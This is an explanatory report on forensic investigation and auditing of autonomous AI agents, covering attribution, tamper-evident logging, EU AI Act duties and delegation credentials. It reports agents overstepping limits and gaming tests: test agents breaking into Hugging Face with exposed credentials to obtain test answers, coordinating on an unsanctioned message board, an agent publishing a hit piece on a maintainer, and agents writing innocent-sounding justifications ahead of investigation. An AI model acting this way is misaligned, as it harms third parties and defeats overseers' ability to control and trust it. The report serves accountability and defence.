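# Investigating and auditing AI agents that run without a human operator

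## What an investigator needs to find out about an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. People use agents to write code, run shops and trade, and an agent can work unsupervised for days. When an agent takes someone's money or breaks into a computer, investigators need to find out what happened and who is responsible. Linking an observed action to the session, the account and finally the person responsible is called attribution. That person is usually the operator, meaning whoever deploys the agent and holds the accounts it uses.

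Investigating AI agents is a young field that draws on digital forensics (recovering evidence from computers), financial investigation and auditing. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) present what they believe is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant, the open-source program OpenClaw.

### How an agent works

The model inside an agent takes in text and returns text, so it cannot send an email or move money itself. A surrounding program, called the scaffolding, carries out these actions in a loop. It sends the model the operator's standing instructions, the task, recent events and any relevant notes from memory. The model returns either an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to open a page or pay an invoice. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the collected text and calls the model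 again. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes this loop in its definition of an agent, which distinguishes agents from chatbots that only converse.

A vendor usually hosts the model, and the operator's program calls it over the internet. The vendor records each call against a customer account. A session is one continuous run of these calls, logged as a unit. An operator may have many instances (running copies) of an agent at once, each with its own sessions.

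An agent's memory persists between sessions. In OpenClaw, it consists mostly of plain text files that the agent can rewrite, so the same request may lead to different actions in March and in April. OpenClaw can also wake on a schedule and act without a message from a human, and it can start sub-agents to do parts of a job. OpenClaw labels a parent agent's orders to a sub-agent "user" in its records, as it does a human's messages, so a careless reader could conclude that a person gave the orders.

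Many models also produce a reasoning trace, the text in which they work out what to do. It is the closest thing to a motive that an investigator will find on a disk. However, Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw stores only what the vendor sends back, which for leading models such as Claude and Gemini is a summary. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) caution in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced the action.

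### What the agent did, what it used and whom it dealt with

In an invented example, called the shop case here, an AI agent runs a web shop and answers buyers by chat. Two hundred people each pay $90 for an order, $18,000 in all, in a cryptocurrency pegged to the US dollar, and nothing arrives. The agent uses a vendor-hosted model, so every model call went through some account. But the shop lists no operator, and nobody can find one.

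Any inquiry into the shop has to establish what the agent did, what resources it used and whom it dealt with.

The first of these is hard to establish because a list of actions does not show who wanted them. Gruber and Hilgert describe the central problem as what the agent did "versus what the user requested, knew, or intended". They sort each action into one of four classes: the user ordered it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent started it unprompted, or the evidence is not enough to decide. The second class may well be large. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent or whether it may pass work on to others. In the shop case, somebody may have told the agent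 to take the money and ship nothing, or a supplier may have dropped out while the agent went on selling, and the buyers could not tell the difference.

An agent's resources can include money, rented computers, accounts and credentials, and its operator may not own all of them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) later reported that the agents had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the remaining two. An inventory of OpenAI's own property would not have included any of these accounts. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) therefore calls for a record of every authentication token, the string a program presents to show a service that it may use an account.

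An agent's counterparties are the people, companies and other agents it deals with. Agents already interact with each other in large numbers. Lacsina (2026) reported in *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* that, according to researchers, thousands of agents had turned an obscure German wiki into a message board. An investigator needs to identify counterparties both to complete the record and to work out who or what is to blame. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that an incident may trace back to whoever started the process, but equally to a malicious agent further down the chain, a malicious tool or garbled communication between agents.

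### What "no human operator" can mean

The phrase covers situations that call for quite different work.

Sometimes the operator is known but was not watching, as with OpenAI. The company was measuring how well its models could attack computers and had reduced their tendency to refuse such work, but it had not told them to touch Hugging Face. The models went there to get the answers to the test. An investigator in this position has someone to question and records to request, but intent is hard to establish. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends on whether someone acted "knowingly" or "intentionally". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that an agent's intention would be hard to attribute to the company, as Tucker (2026) reported in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. Michael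 Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, sees room for a case against a company that tests its agents recklessly. If he is right, the most important records are those from before the incident that show what the company knew about the model and which barriers it had put up.

In other cases the operator is hidden or gone. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered or read the article. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted alone, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. He could only estimate because he had no activity log (a time-stamped record of an agent's inputs, outputs and actions) beyond what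 the agent did on the code-sharing site GitHub. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, so better evidence may never turn up.

Rathbun's operator at least said something, but some agents have no known operator. *Incident Investigations* (2026), the nonprofit Transluce's list of agent activity on the public internet, has two October entries marked "Model and operator unknown". In one, an agent had split its code across 42 web addresses to answer a single exam question. The model and operator are also unknown in the shop case.

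An agent can also act through a company that is registered, holds accounts and signs contracts, but in which software makes all the decisions. Lawyers took up this idea before today's agents existed; Kolt cites Shawn Bayern's 2021 book *Autonomous Organizations*. The investigator starts with the company's name and address but may find that no human there chose the act. The next step is to look for the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever name is on the register, though that person may truthfully say they gave no order.

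### Who holds the evidence

The traces of a single agent usually lie with several organisations that have no particular reason to talk to each other.

| Holder | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's machine | Instructions, memory files, tool calls and their results, credentials, schedules | Reasoning that the vendor withheld; whatever the operator deleted |
| Model vendor | Input, output, time, session and account for each model call | What the agent did in the outside world; how the operator's software altered material before the call |
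| Cloud host | The customer's account, bills, rented machines, network connections | Why the agent made those connections |
| Payment firm | Transfers, and the account holder's identity where the firm checked it | What the agent promised the buyer; which session triggered the transfer |
| Affected party | Messages, requests, source accounts, the loss itself | The vendor, the session and the account behind the agent |

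*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "observability gap" for the difference between what a vendor can see and what outsiders can see. The Hugging Face break-in shows how wide that gap can be. The company's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) left open which model had driven the attack. It also left open whether a vendor hosted the model or the attacker ran an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. OpenAI's security team had meanwhile noticed odd activity on its own side. The two teams connected their findings only after they made contact, and OpenAI named itself publicly on July 21.

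That case was about as favourable as an investigator could hope for, because the operator was also the model vendor, was watching its own network, and cooperated. In the shop case, the buyers have their chat messages and the address they sent the money to. The vendor very likely has the same chats, but they are scattered among all its other customers' sessions, and it has no reason to look for them. Investigating is harder still when an agent uses several vendors. Rathbun's operator switched between models from different companies, so no single company had a complete record.

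Records may also be deleted before an investigator asks for them. Under Anthropic's 2025 terms, as Ezell and colleagues describe them, the company kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Approved customers could get contracts under which it stored nothing by default. If a buyer waits three weeks for a parcel and then spends two more arguing with the shop's chatbot, the 30 days have passed since the order.

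Outside evidence can prove that an agent did something, but it is much weaker proof that the agent did nothing else. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours investigating reported attacks by OpenAI agents on the Australian government and other organisations, using only public data. They established that agents had got into staging environments (the copies of a site on which developers try out changes) and had probed many more sites. They could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible.

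An investigator depends on intermediaries for the rest, meaning the banks, exchanges, cloud hosts and model vendors whose services an agent needs. Authorities can require these businesses to check their customers, or to hand over records in response to a subpoena, a warrant or another legally binding demand.

### Investigation and audit

An investigator starts with a suspicion, raised by a loss or an odd event, and works back towards a person using whatever records survive. An auditor doesn't need a suspicion and typically starts with the operator named in the contract, then checks whether the operator's agents kept within their limits and whether the records are complete. Auditors can also demand better records in future, but these won't help an investigation into something that has already happened.

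Chocron and colleagues think that existing investigative methods are good enough for individual incidents. They worry about throughput, since every incident needs its own inquiry across several organisations, with separate permissions and delays. The shop case supports their concern, because few police forces would send demands to a vendor, an exchange and a cloud host over $90, and the 200 buyers do not know of one another. An audit at the vendor might detect what no single victim would pursue. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* describes "scanners", automated methods that detect patterns in logs either while a model runs or afterwards. A scanner can search thousands of sessions for a shop that never ships. But an operator in hiding will not volunteer for an audit, so it has to happen at the intermediaries.

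### The 2024 proposal for visibility

Much of the current thinking about both kinds of work goes back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which appeared about seven months before OpenAI released its first agent. It defines visibility as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how, and it assesses three ways of getting that information. Agent identifiers would show the other party to an interaction that an agent was involved and, in some versions, which agent and on whose behalf. Real-time monitoring would flag or block bad behaviour as it occurred, and could do so without storing anything. Activity logs, kept by both the company serving the agent and the providers of its tools, would let investigators reconstruct events later.

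One of their examples resembles the shop case. A regulator hears of an agent running financial scams, finds an identifier in the transactions, looks up its record and asks the company serving the agent to investigate or shut it down. If the shop's payments included such an identifier, attribution might take an afternoon.

Chan and colleagues did not call for immediate adoption. They worried most about privacy, because a log of an agent that runs someone's errands also reveals much about that person's life. They also noted that the scheme depends on companies that serve models to the public, and that people can bypass those companies by downloading a model and running it on their own hardware. For such cases, they suggested that cloud hosts could detect very large deployments, and that banks and other services could refuse agents without an identifier.

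The tracing method of Chocron and colleagues also works only where a vendor hosts the model. They defend this limit by arguing that even malicious operators want the strongest models and the convenience of renting them. That fairly describes most agents today, but running a model without a vendor is also practical. When commercial models refused to process the attack data from the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff analyzed it with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, and no outside vendor holds a record of the work. A fraudulent shop could run its agent the same way. The vendor's row in the table would then be empty, and the investigator would have to work from the cloud host (if there is one), the payments and the buyers.

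## Deciding what an agent must record

Investigators can only use records that somebody chose to keep before the incident. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that operators sign and publish a "readiness profile" before their agents start work. The profile would list the channels the operator records, the channels it knows it doesn't record, and how long it will keep the records. A court could then tell evidence that nobody ever collected from evidence that has gone missing. HANSARD is a design and not yet a working system, but it covers most of the choices an operator has to make.

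### Which events to log

For each pass through the agent loop, a log needs at least the model's input and output, any tool call and the tool's response. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, adds memory, permissions and communication between agents. The table applies these items to the shop case.

| Event | What to record | Question it could settle in the shop case |
|---|---|---|
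| Model call | Full input and output, any reasoning text the vendor returns, model version and settings | Did anyone tell the agent to ship nothing? |
| Tool call | Tool and version, arguments, response, identity used | Did the agent ever place an order with a supplier? |
| Permission change | Old and new permissions, and who approved the change | Who allowed the agent to take payments? |
| Memory change | Each read and write, with its time | When did a note about skipping orders first appear? |
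| Message to another agent | Sender, recipient, content | Did a supplier's agent report that the goods had run out? |
| Delegation | Who passed on which task, to whom, with what limits | Which sub-agent handled shipping, and on whose orders? |

*Beyond Predictable Paths* also separates what an agent could do from what it did. A report should record which tools the agent had and which it used, and how much autonomy its designers allowed and how much it exercised. In the shop case, this distinction could matter more than any single message, because if the agent never had a tool for ordering or shipping goods, somebody built a shop that could not deliver them.

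An agent's permissions can change in the middle of a job, so the record needs to include their history. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of an agent that can only read a calendar until a user approves a request at 10:02, which lets it write to the calendar too. For each change, their format stores the old state, the new state, the trigger and the person responsible. By replaying these entries in order, an auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

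If the log records the model version, the random seed, the settings and every tool response, an investigator can rerun the agent using the recorded responses and test what would have happened without a particular message. This may fail with a vendor-hosted model, since vendors can change a model without notice. Sardianos and colleagues advise investigators in that position to withhold any claim about causes.

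A log entry showing where an agent clicked on a web page is almost useless unless it also shows what the agent clicked, such as an "approve" button. Timestamps alone may also put events in the wrong order, because clocks on different machines disagree.

### Who should capture the record

Having the agent's own software write the log is the easiest arrangement but also the weakest, because an agent with access to a command line may be able to edit the file. The log can also be unreliable even if the agent never deliberately tampers with it. Li, Li and Li (2026) warn in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* that text planted by an attacker can distort an agent's logs and persist in long-term storage.

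Sardianos and colleagues design for three adversaries. One is an outsider who plants instructions in material the agent reads. Another is an agent that acts in anticipation of a later investigation, for example by writing innocent-sounding reasons for what it does. The last is a party that controls part of the logging system and can omit, reorder or invent entries. Their first requirement is therefore that capture happen outside the agents' sphere of influence. They place recorders, which they call witnesses, at five points that an agent has to pass in order to act:

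- calls to the model
- calls to tools
- messages between agents
- writes to memory
- delegation of tasks

A witness, the program that keeps the record, is ordinary software, so instructions hidden in the text it records cannot steer it. It signs each entry with a key held in a protected part of the processor. The record also includes the agent's explanation of its own conduct, which the investigator treats as something to account for and gives no weight as testimony.

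HANSARD has six further requirements. The record must make it possible to prove that nothing is missing from a channel, as well as that nothing has changed. It must span several organisations without exposing their proprietary internals. Live monitoring must use the same sealed record as the later investigation, without being able to alter it. The other three requirements concern conclusions. Investigators must work out what depended on what from the evidence, be able to assign degrees of blame even when several agents could each have caused the harm, and state the basis and likely error of every claim.

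The quality of an agent's records limits what anyone may conclude later. Under HANSARD, a system without sealed capture supports only hypotheses. A sealed and complete log from one witness supports a description of events, and a claim about causes also requires replay. Naming a responsible party requires corroboration from independent witnesses in different organisations, which the operator has to arrange before the incident. This rule is stricter than many investigators will want to follow, but it guards against confidently accusing the wrong person because of a neat log from a single interested party.

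Kühlewind and Birkholz instead divide the recording among the parties involved. The user's system records instructions and approvals, the agent's side records actions and delegations, and each outside service records the requests it receives. An auditor then compares these records. They also want the audit store, which holds the records, to be separate from the agent, since records an agent keeps about itself cannot prove anything to a third party. They allow a cheaper version in which each agent's operator runs its own store, but this requires more trust in that operator.

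The second design is more promising for the shop case, because a hidden operator will not install witnesses, but a payment firm or a supplier might keep its own records anyway. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede, however, that their architecture fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a wider problem. An organisation can control every agent in its own system, but it depends on shared rules once its agents deal with other organisations, and there may be no governing authority on the open internet.

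### How a log reveals tampering

A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect whether somebody has altered or deleted an entry. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint called a hash, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

The simplest design is a hash chain. Suppose the shop's log has four entries: (1) a buyer pays $90, (2) the agent orders from the supplier, (3) the supplier replies that it has no stock, and (4) the agent takes another payment. The logger hashes the first entry. It then joins that hash to the second entry and hashes the result, and continues in the same way:

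h₁ = H(e₁)
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂)
h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)
h₄ = H(h₃ ‖ e₄)

Here H is the hash function, e₁ to e₄ are the entries, and ‖ means "joined to". An operator might delete e₃ to hide that the shop kept selling without stock. Anyone who recomputes the chain would then get H(h₂ ‖ e₄), which does not match h₄.

This works only if the operator cannot also replace h₄, so the logger has to store the latest hash somewhere the operator cannot change it. In HANSARD, the witnesses continuously publish their latest hashes to a transparency log, a public register that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. The operator can still rewrite entries made since the last publication, so longer intervals leave more entries exposed.

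Chains are a clumsy way to check a single entry. To verify an entry in the middle of a log of a million, a checker needs the half million entries that follow it. At 4 KB each, that is 2 GB of data, and the checker would have to read half of the shop's records to confirm one payment.

A Merkle tree solves this by hashing entries in pairs. With the same four entries, the logger proceeds as follows:

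1. Hash each entry separately, giving a, b, c and d.
2. Hash the pairs, giving p = H(a ‖ b) and q = H(c ‖ d).
3. Hash the two results together, giving the root, r = H(p ‖ q), and publish it.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the logger hands over the entry along with d and p. The checker hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get q, combines p with q, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, the entry was in the log when the logger published the root.

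The proof for a log of four entries took two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similarly short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's, so nobody has dropped old entries.

Neither structure can show that an event entered the log. If the recorder left out the supplier's reply, the tree built from the remaining entries still has no flaws. HANSARD partly remedies this by numbering the entries on each channel. If the log contains messages 41, 42 and 44, an investigator can tell that 43 existed, and an alarm can go off as soon as 44 arrives. The numbering covers only channels that have a witness, so a supplier's phone call to the operator leaves no gap, and neither does a message that an agent hides inside innocuous text. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want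 a list of the unrecorded channels before anyone calls a log complete.

### How much to keep, and for how long

Logs take little storage if the entries are small. An agent that takes 5,000 actions a day and records 4 KB for each produces 20 MB a day, or about 3.7 GB in six months. The 20-hash proof would cover the roughly 915,000 entries from that period.

4 KB is enough for a tool call and a short result, but not for everything the model took in. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends keeping as much of that input as possible, because manipulated text may exist only briefly during a run. If every action involved a model call with 400 KB of input (around 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process), the same agent would generate 2 GB a day and about 370 GB in six months. Much of the input repeats from one call to the next, so a logger can store each passage once and refer to it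 by its hash. It is not yet clear how much this reduces the total in practice, or how much delay recording at all five HANSARD points would add.

The usual legal minimum for keeping logs in Europe is six months, which may be too short. An attacker can corrupt an agent's memory gradually, and the logs of the first changes may be gone before anyone notices. Lawsuits often take even longer.

Sardianos and colleagues propose keeping hashes for years after deleting the content. For the agent above, ten years of hashes would take up less than 600 MB. If a buyer had saved an exact copy of a deleted entry, the stored hash would prove the copy genuine, even if the operator called it a forgery. The hashes could not be used to recover a deleted conversation.

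### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit logging duties, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review's summary, the stand-alone uses that Annex III lists as high-risk include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI built into products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices. Neither annex would normally apply to a shop agent or to an agent like MJ Rathbun that contributes code and writes articles.

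For systems that do qualify, three articles divide the work:

- Article 12 concerns design. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a system must be technically capable of recording events automatically over its lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
- Article 19 applies to providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market. They must keep the automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* adds that providers must give authorities access on request and explain to customers how to collect and interpret the logs.
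- Article 26(6) puts a similar six-month minimum on deployers, who use the system professionally. The guide *Record keeping* notes that special provisions apply to law enforcement authorities and financial institutions.

The Act is vague about what a log must contain. Article 12 prescribes minimum fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that the Act prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, so an operator could comply and still record too little to answer most of the questions in the table above.

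None of the three duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed them. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. Annex I systems follow on August 2, 2028. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must carry the logging duties for AI in machinery over into the separate machinery rules.

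Article 73 sets a separate duty for providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which has applied since August 2, 2026. Its practical effect so far is doubtful, because the amendments also postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. The duty also depends on harm of a kind the Act lists, so a provider who discovers that an attacker has taken over an agent, but finds no such harm, does not have to report the takeover under Article 73.

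### Incident reports and traceable delegation

A log may run to gigabytes, whereas an incident report has to be short enough for someone outside the organization to use. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues proposed a framework for analyzing agent incidents, mainly accidents and misbehavior. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adapts the idea to attacks on agents. Its format adds records of memory reads and writes, which can expose tampering, and of the chain of delegation and trust boundaries, which can show where a breach began. The format also includes two descriptions of any group of agents, one as designed and one as it actually ran.

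Reports create their own risks. An attacker might break into a rival's system so that the law would force the rival to disclose how it works. The paper proposes keeping the detailed evidence separate from the published report, which would give broad categories rather than a narrative. It also cites European aviation rules, which make reporting mandatory but remove names and avoid punishing the reporter.

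*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a record for each session and a package of evidence for regulators. It is one of several drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

The IETF drafts matter most where one agent hands work to another. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To find out which agent went wrong, the user needs records from three organisations. Their draft attaches a shared trace number, a reference to the preceding event and the chain of parties on whose behalf the agent is acting to every request, so that the three sets of records can be linked.

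It is harder to show that each agent stayed within its authority. An agent should never pass on more authority than it has, but the IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that often only the issuing organisation's policy enforces this. A company at the end of the chain cannot tell from the credential alone whether this rule was followed.

Standardization is at an early stage, and a finished standard is probably years away. In May 2026 Kühlewind, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for a session to prepare an IETF working group on auditing AI agents. Thomas Fossati objected on a mailing list that the plan overlapped with several existing groups (IETF, *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026). The IETF declined the request on July 6, but AUDIT got a session at the November meeting in San Francisco. The session's longest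 slot on the IETF agenda, half an hour, was scheduled for discussing scope and charter.

### Privacy, security and long retention

Chan and colleagues worried in 2024 about what an agent's log reveals about its user. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) explains that a browsing history might show that someone looked at airline websites, while an agent's instructions might show that the person has a medical condition, a tight budget and a job interview they are hiding from their employer. Shared trace numbers make this worse because they could let companies combine their data on the same person.

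Logs can also be a security risk. Li and colleagues list them among the places where agents leak access tokens and session data. But *Beyond Predictable Paths* calls for investigators to have a record of the tokens an agent used. Storing a hash of each token would address both concerns, because an investigator could match the hash against a service's records, but a thief could not use it to log in.

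Hashes also help with privacy. Kühlewind and Birkholz would let the public register hold only the hash of a conversation, while the text stays elsewhere under access controls or encrypted so that only a named auditor can read it. An inclusion proof then allows selective disclosure. The shop's payment firm could give the court one buyer's entry and 20 hashes, and the court could verify that entry without seeing the other buyers' entries. The logger should mix a random value into each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short entry, such as a name and an amount, and check the guess against the hash. Even with the random value, a public registration still reveals that something happened at a particular time.

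HANSARD similarly limits who may read the content: each organisation publishes its hashes but discloses content only under legal process. That suits a criminal case, but the traveller with the wrong ticket has no subpoena for a $2,000 problem and would need a simpler right to see the entries about that booking.

These measures answer much of the objection to keeping logs, but one of them makes investigation harder. To stop companies from linking a person's activities, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving an agent a different identifier at each service, or replacing the chain of names with an opaque code when a request leaves an organisation. Only the originating side keeps the key to the code. This is sensible protection for an ordinary user, but in the shop case the operator nobody can find would hold the key, so investigators could not get it from them.

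Retention periods should also vary by type of record. Permission changes, delegations and the fact that each tool call occurred take up little space and usually reveal less than full conversations do. An operator could keep these records for several years and delete conversations after six months or a year, unless an investigator asks for a hold. The drawback is that deleting the conversations also deletes the instructions in them, which are the best evidence of intent.

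## Giving agents identifiers that lead to a responsible person

Even a complete log may not show who is responsible for an agent. If the shop in the earlier example had kept perfect records, an investigator could show that the agent took the buyers' money and never ordered any goods, and still not know whom to charge. An agent identifier could solve this problem if it led to a responsible person.

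### What an identifier can identify

People use the word "agent" loosely, so an agent's identifier could refer to several different things. Flanagan reports that engineers ran into this problem at the IETF's November meeting while discussing OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another service. OAuth assigns identifiers to client programs, but its users have not always been clear whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it.

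| What the identifier refers to | Question it answers | Use in the shop case |
|---|---|---|
| Software, including model and version | Do other agents share this fault? | Finding other shops that run the same program |
| Instance | Which running copy did this? | Finding the session that took a particular payment |
| Operator | Who answers for it? | Finding someone to question or sue |
| Delegated authority | Was the agent allowed to do this? | Checking whether anyone let the agent take payments |

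Flanagan points out that knowing which software is making a request helps a service very little in deciding whether to grant it. A service can also check an agent's authority without learning who gave it that authority. A supplier filling a $500 order needs to know that the agent is allowed to spend $500, and perhaps nothing else, but an investigator usually needs the name of the person who authorized the agent.

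*IDs for AI Systems*, another 2024 paper led by Alan Chan, proposes identifiers for instances of AI systems, where an instance can be as small as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with an instance could look up information attached to its identifier, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an incident.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human principal, the person the AI acts for. They compare it to banks' checks on their customers. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another as lasting actors with stable, coherent goals. They want it because agents make many decisions that no human reviews, so holding humans liable will not always prevent harm. The law would then have to penalise the agent itself, which deters harm only if the penalty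 reaches the right agent. They think proposals like *IDs for AI Systems* could provide thin identity but not thick.

A hypothetical story set in 2030 illustrates the difficulty of tracing agents to a responsible person. A householder lets Claude speed up the home internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7 and sends out cheap Qwen agents, which consult a network-mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and the approval came from something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody claims.

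Copying poses little problem for thin identity. The original Claude and its 17 copies all work for the householder, and so would 17,000 copies. It is much harder to say whether they are one actor or 18, since they began identical but then had separate tasks and memories.

Thin identity is also harder to apply to a swarm that crosses company boundaries. The GPT-7 service and the mapping service have their own operators, so an investigator must establish which agent did what before naming anyone. Each agent would need to present proof of its principal whenever it dealt with an outside service. If the services kept that proof, the deletion of the Qwen agents would matter much less. A label that an agent gives itself, such as "build 3847.20b", is not proof because any program can send the same text.

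The July break-in at Hugging Face was a real test of this kind. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them carried out the attack. Thin identity links all 1,200 agents to OpenAI, and instance identifiers could separate the 700 from the rest. Whether the 700 count as one actor hardly affects who is responsible for them, but it matters for containment, because shutting down one copy achieves little if the others pursue the same goal.

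Investigators can therefore do a lot with thin identity while people still debate thick identity. Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with a company that AIs run and humans own.

### How a signed delegation credential works

A delegation credential is a digitally signed statement that an agent may act for someone within certain limits. Each party signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters even one character of the statement, the check fails.

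Suppose an honest shopkeeper wants an agent to buy stock and arrange deliveries. A register has checked her passport and issues this invented credential:

- **Issuer:** the register
- **Principal:** P-7731, a code that the register can match to her name
- **Agent:** the public key of agent A
- **Powers:** buy stock and book deliveries, up to $5,000 in total
- **Delegation:** agent A may pass on powers once
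- **Valid:** March 1 to March 31
- **Revocation:** the address of a list of cancelled credentials
- **Signature:** made with the register's private key

Alternatively, the shopkeeper could sign the grant herself, and the register would certify only that the key is hers. The register would then have no record of what she lets her agents do.

When agent A orders stock, it attaches the credential and signs the order with its own private key. The supplier checks the register's signature, the dates, the revocation list and the limits. It also checks the signature on the order against the public key in the credential, so it will reject an order from a thief who has copied only the credential.

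Agent A now creates sub-agent B to book deliveries. A signs a second credential, which names B's public key, allows B to spend up to $200 on deliveries for one hour, and bars B from delegating further. B presents both credentials to a courier. The courier confirms that the register issued A's credential, that A issued B's, and that B's powers fall within A's. If A had written $10,000 into B's credential, the courier would see that this exceeded A's own limit of $5,000. Arbel and colleagues propose a similar arrangement in which a human owner gives a certificate to an AI manager, and the manager grants narrower permissions to the AIs below it.

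This check does not cover combined spending. If A creates 40 sub-agents with a $200 limit each, every credential is valid on its own, but together they allow $8,000 of spending. Someone, most likely the payment firm, has to keep a running total.

The shopkeeper cancels A's credential by telling the register, which adds the credential to its list of cancelled ones. B also loses its powers if the courier checks both credentials. A courier that downloads the list once an hour could accept a cancelled credential for up to an hour. The register could limit the exposure about as well without a list by issuing credentials that expire after an hour, but the agent would then need 24 renewals a day, and a failure at the register would stop it working.

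An investigator can read from the courier's copy who vouched for the agent, the principal's code, the chain from A to B, and what each was allowed to do and when. The register can supply the principal's name. The investigator can also check whether an action was within the agent's authority. A $180 delivery was, but gift cards were not, so the seller should have refused if B had tried to buy them.

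The credential does not record what the shopkeeper told the agent, so it is poor evidence of intent. It also cannot show which model was using the key. The signature would look the same if a human, or a thief who had stolen the private key, had signed the order.

### Estonia's agent code

On June 17, 2026, Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, backed a plan for official "AI ID codes". An agent today usually logs in as its user, with access to everything the user can reach (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). The service's records may therefore not show an investigator whether the user or the agent acted. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), agents would act for people, companies or organisations under specific limits. An agent might be able only to view data, prepare a document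 or act within a financial limit.

*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) describes an Estonian plan that would extend the country's existing systems for identity and delegated authority to AI agents without making them legal persons. Ilves rejects the claim in some headlines that Estonia would give bots legal rights.

By October the plan was smaller. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that only individuals would be able to register at first, with one agent each. The code would link the agent to a person in a shared register, where authorities could check whom it was acting for. Liina Vahtras, the economy minister, said the codes would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name, and would not give agents identities of their own.

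The government allowed 12 days for consultation on the draft law, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости. Cybernetica, a company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry approved it by the deadline, but the State Chancellery, which supports the government's work, did.

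Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, argued that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to what the Estonian ID card provides. If people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, overall security could fall.

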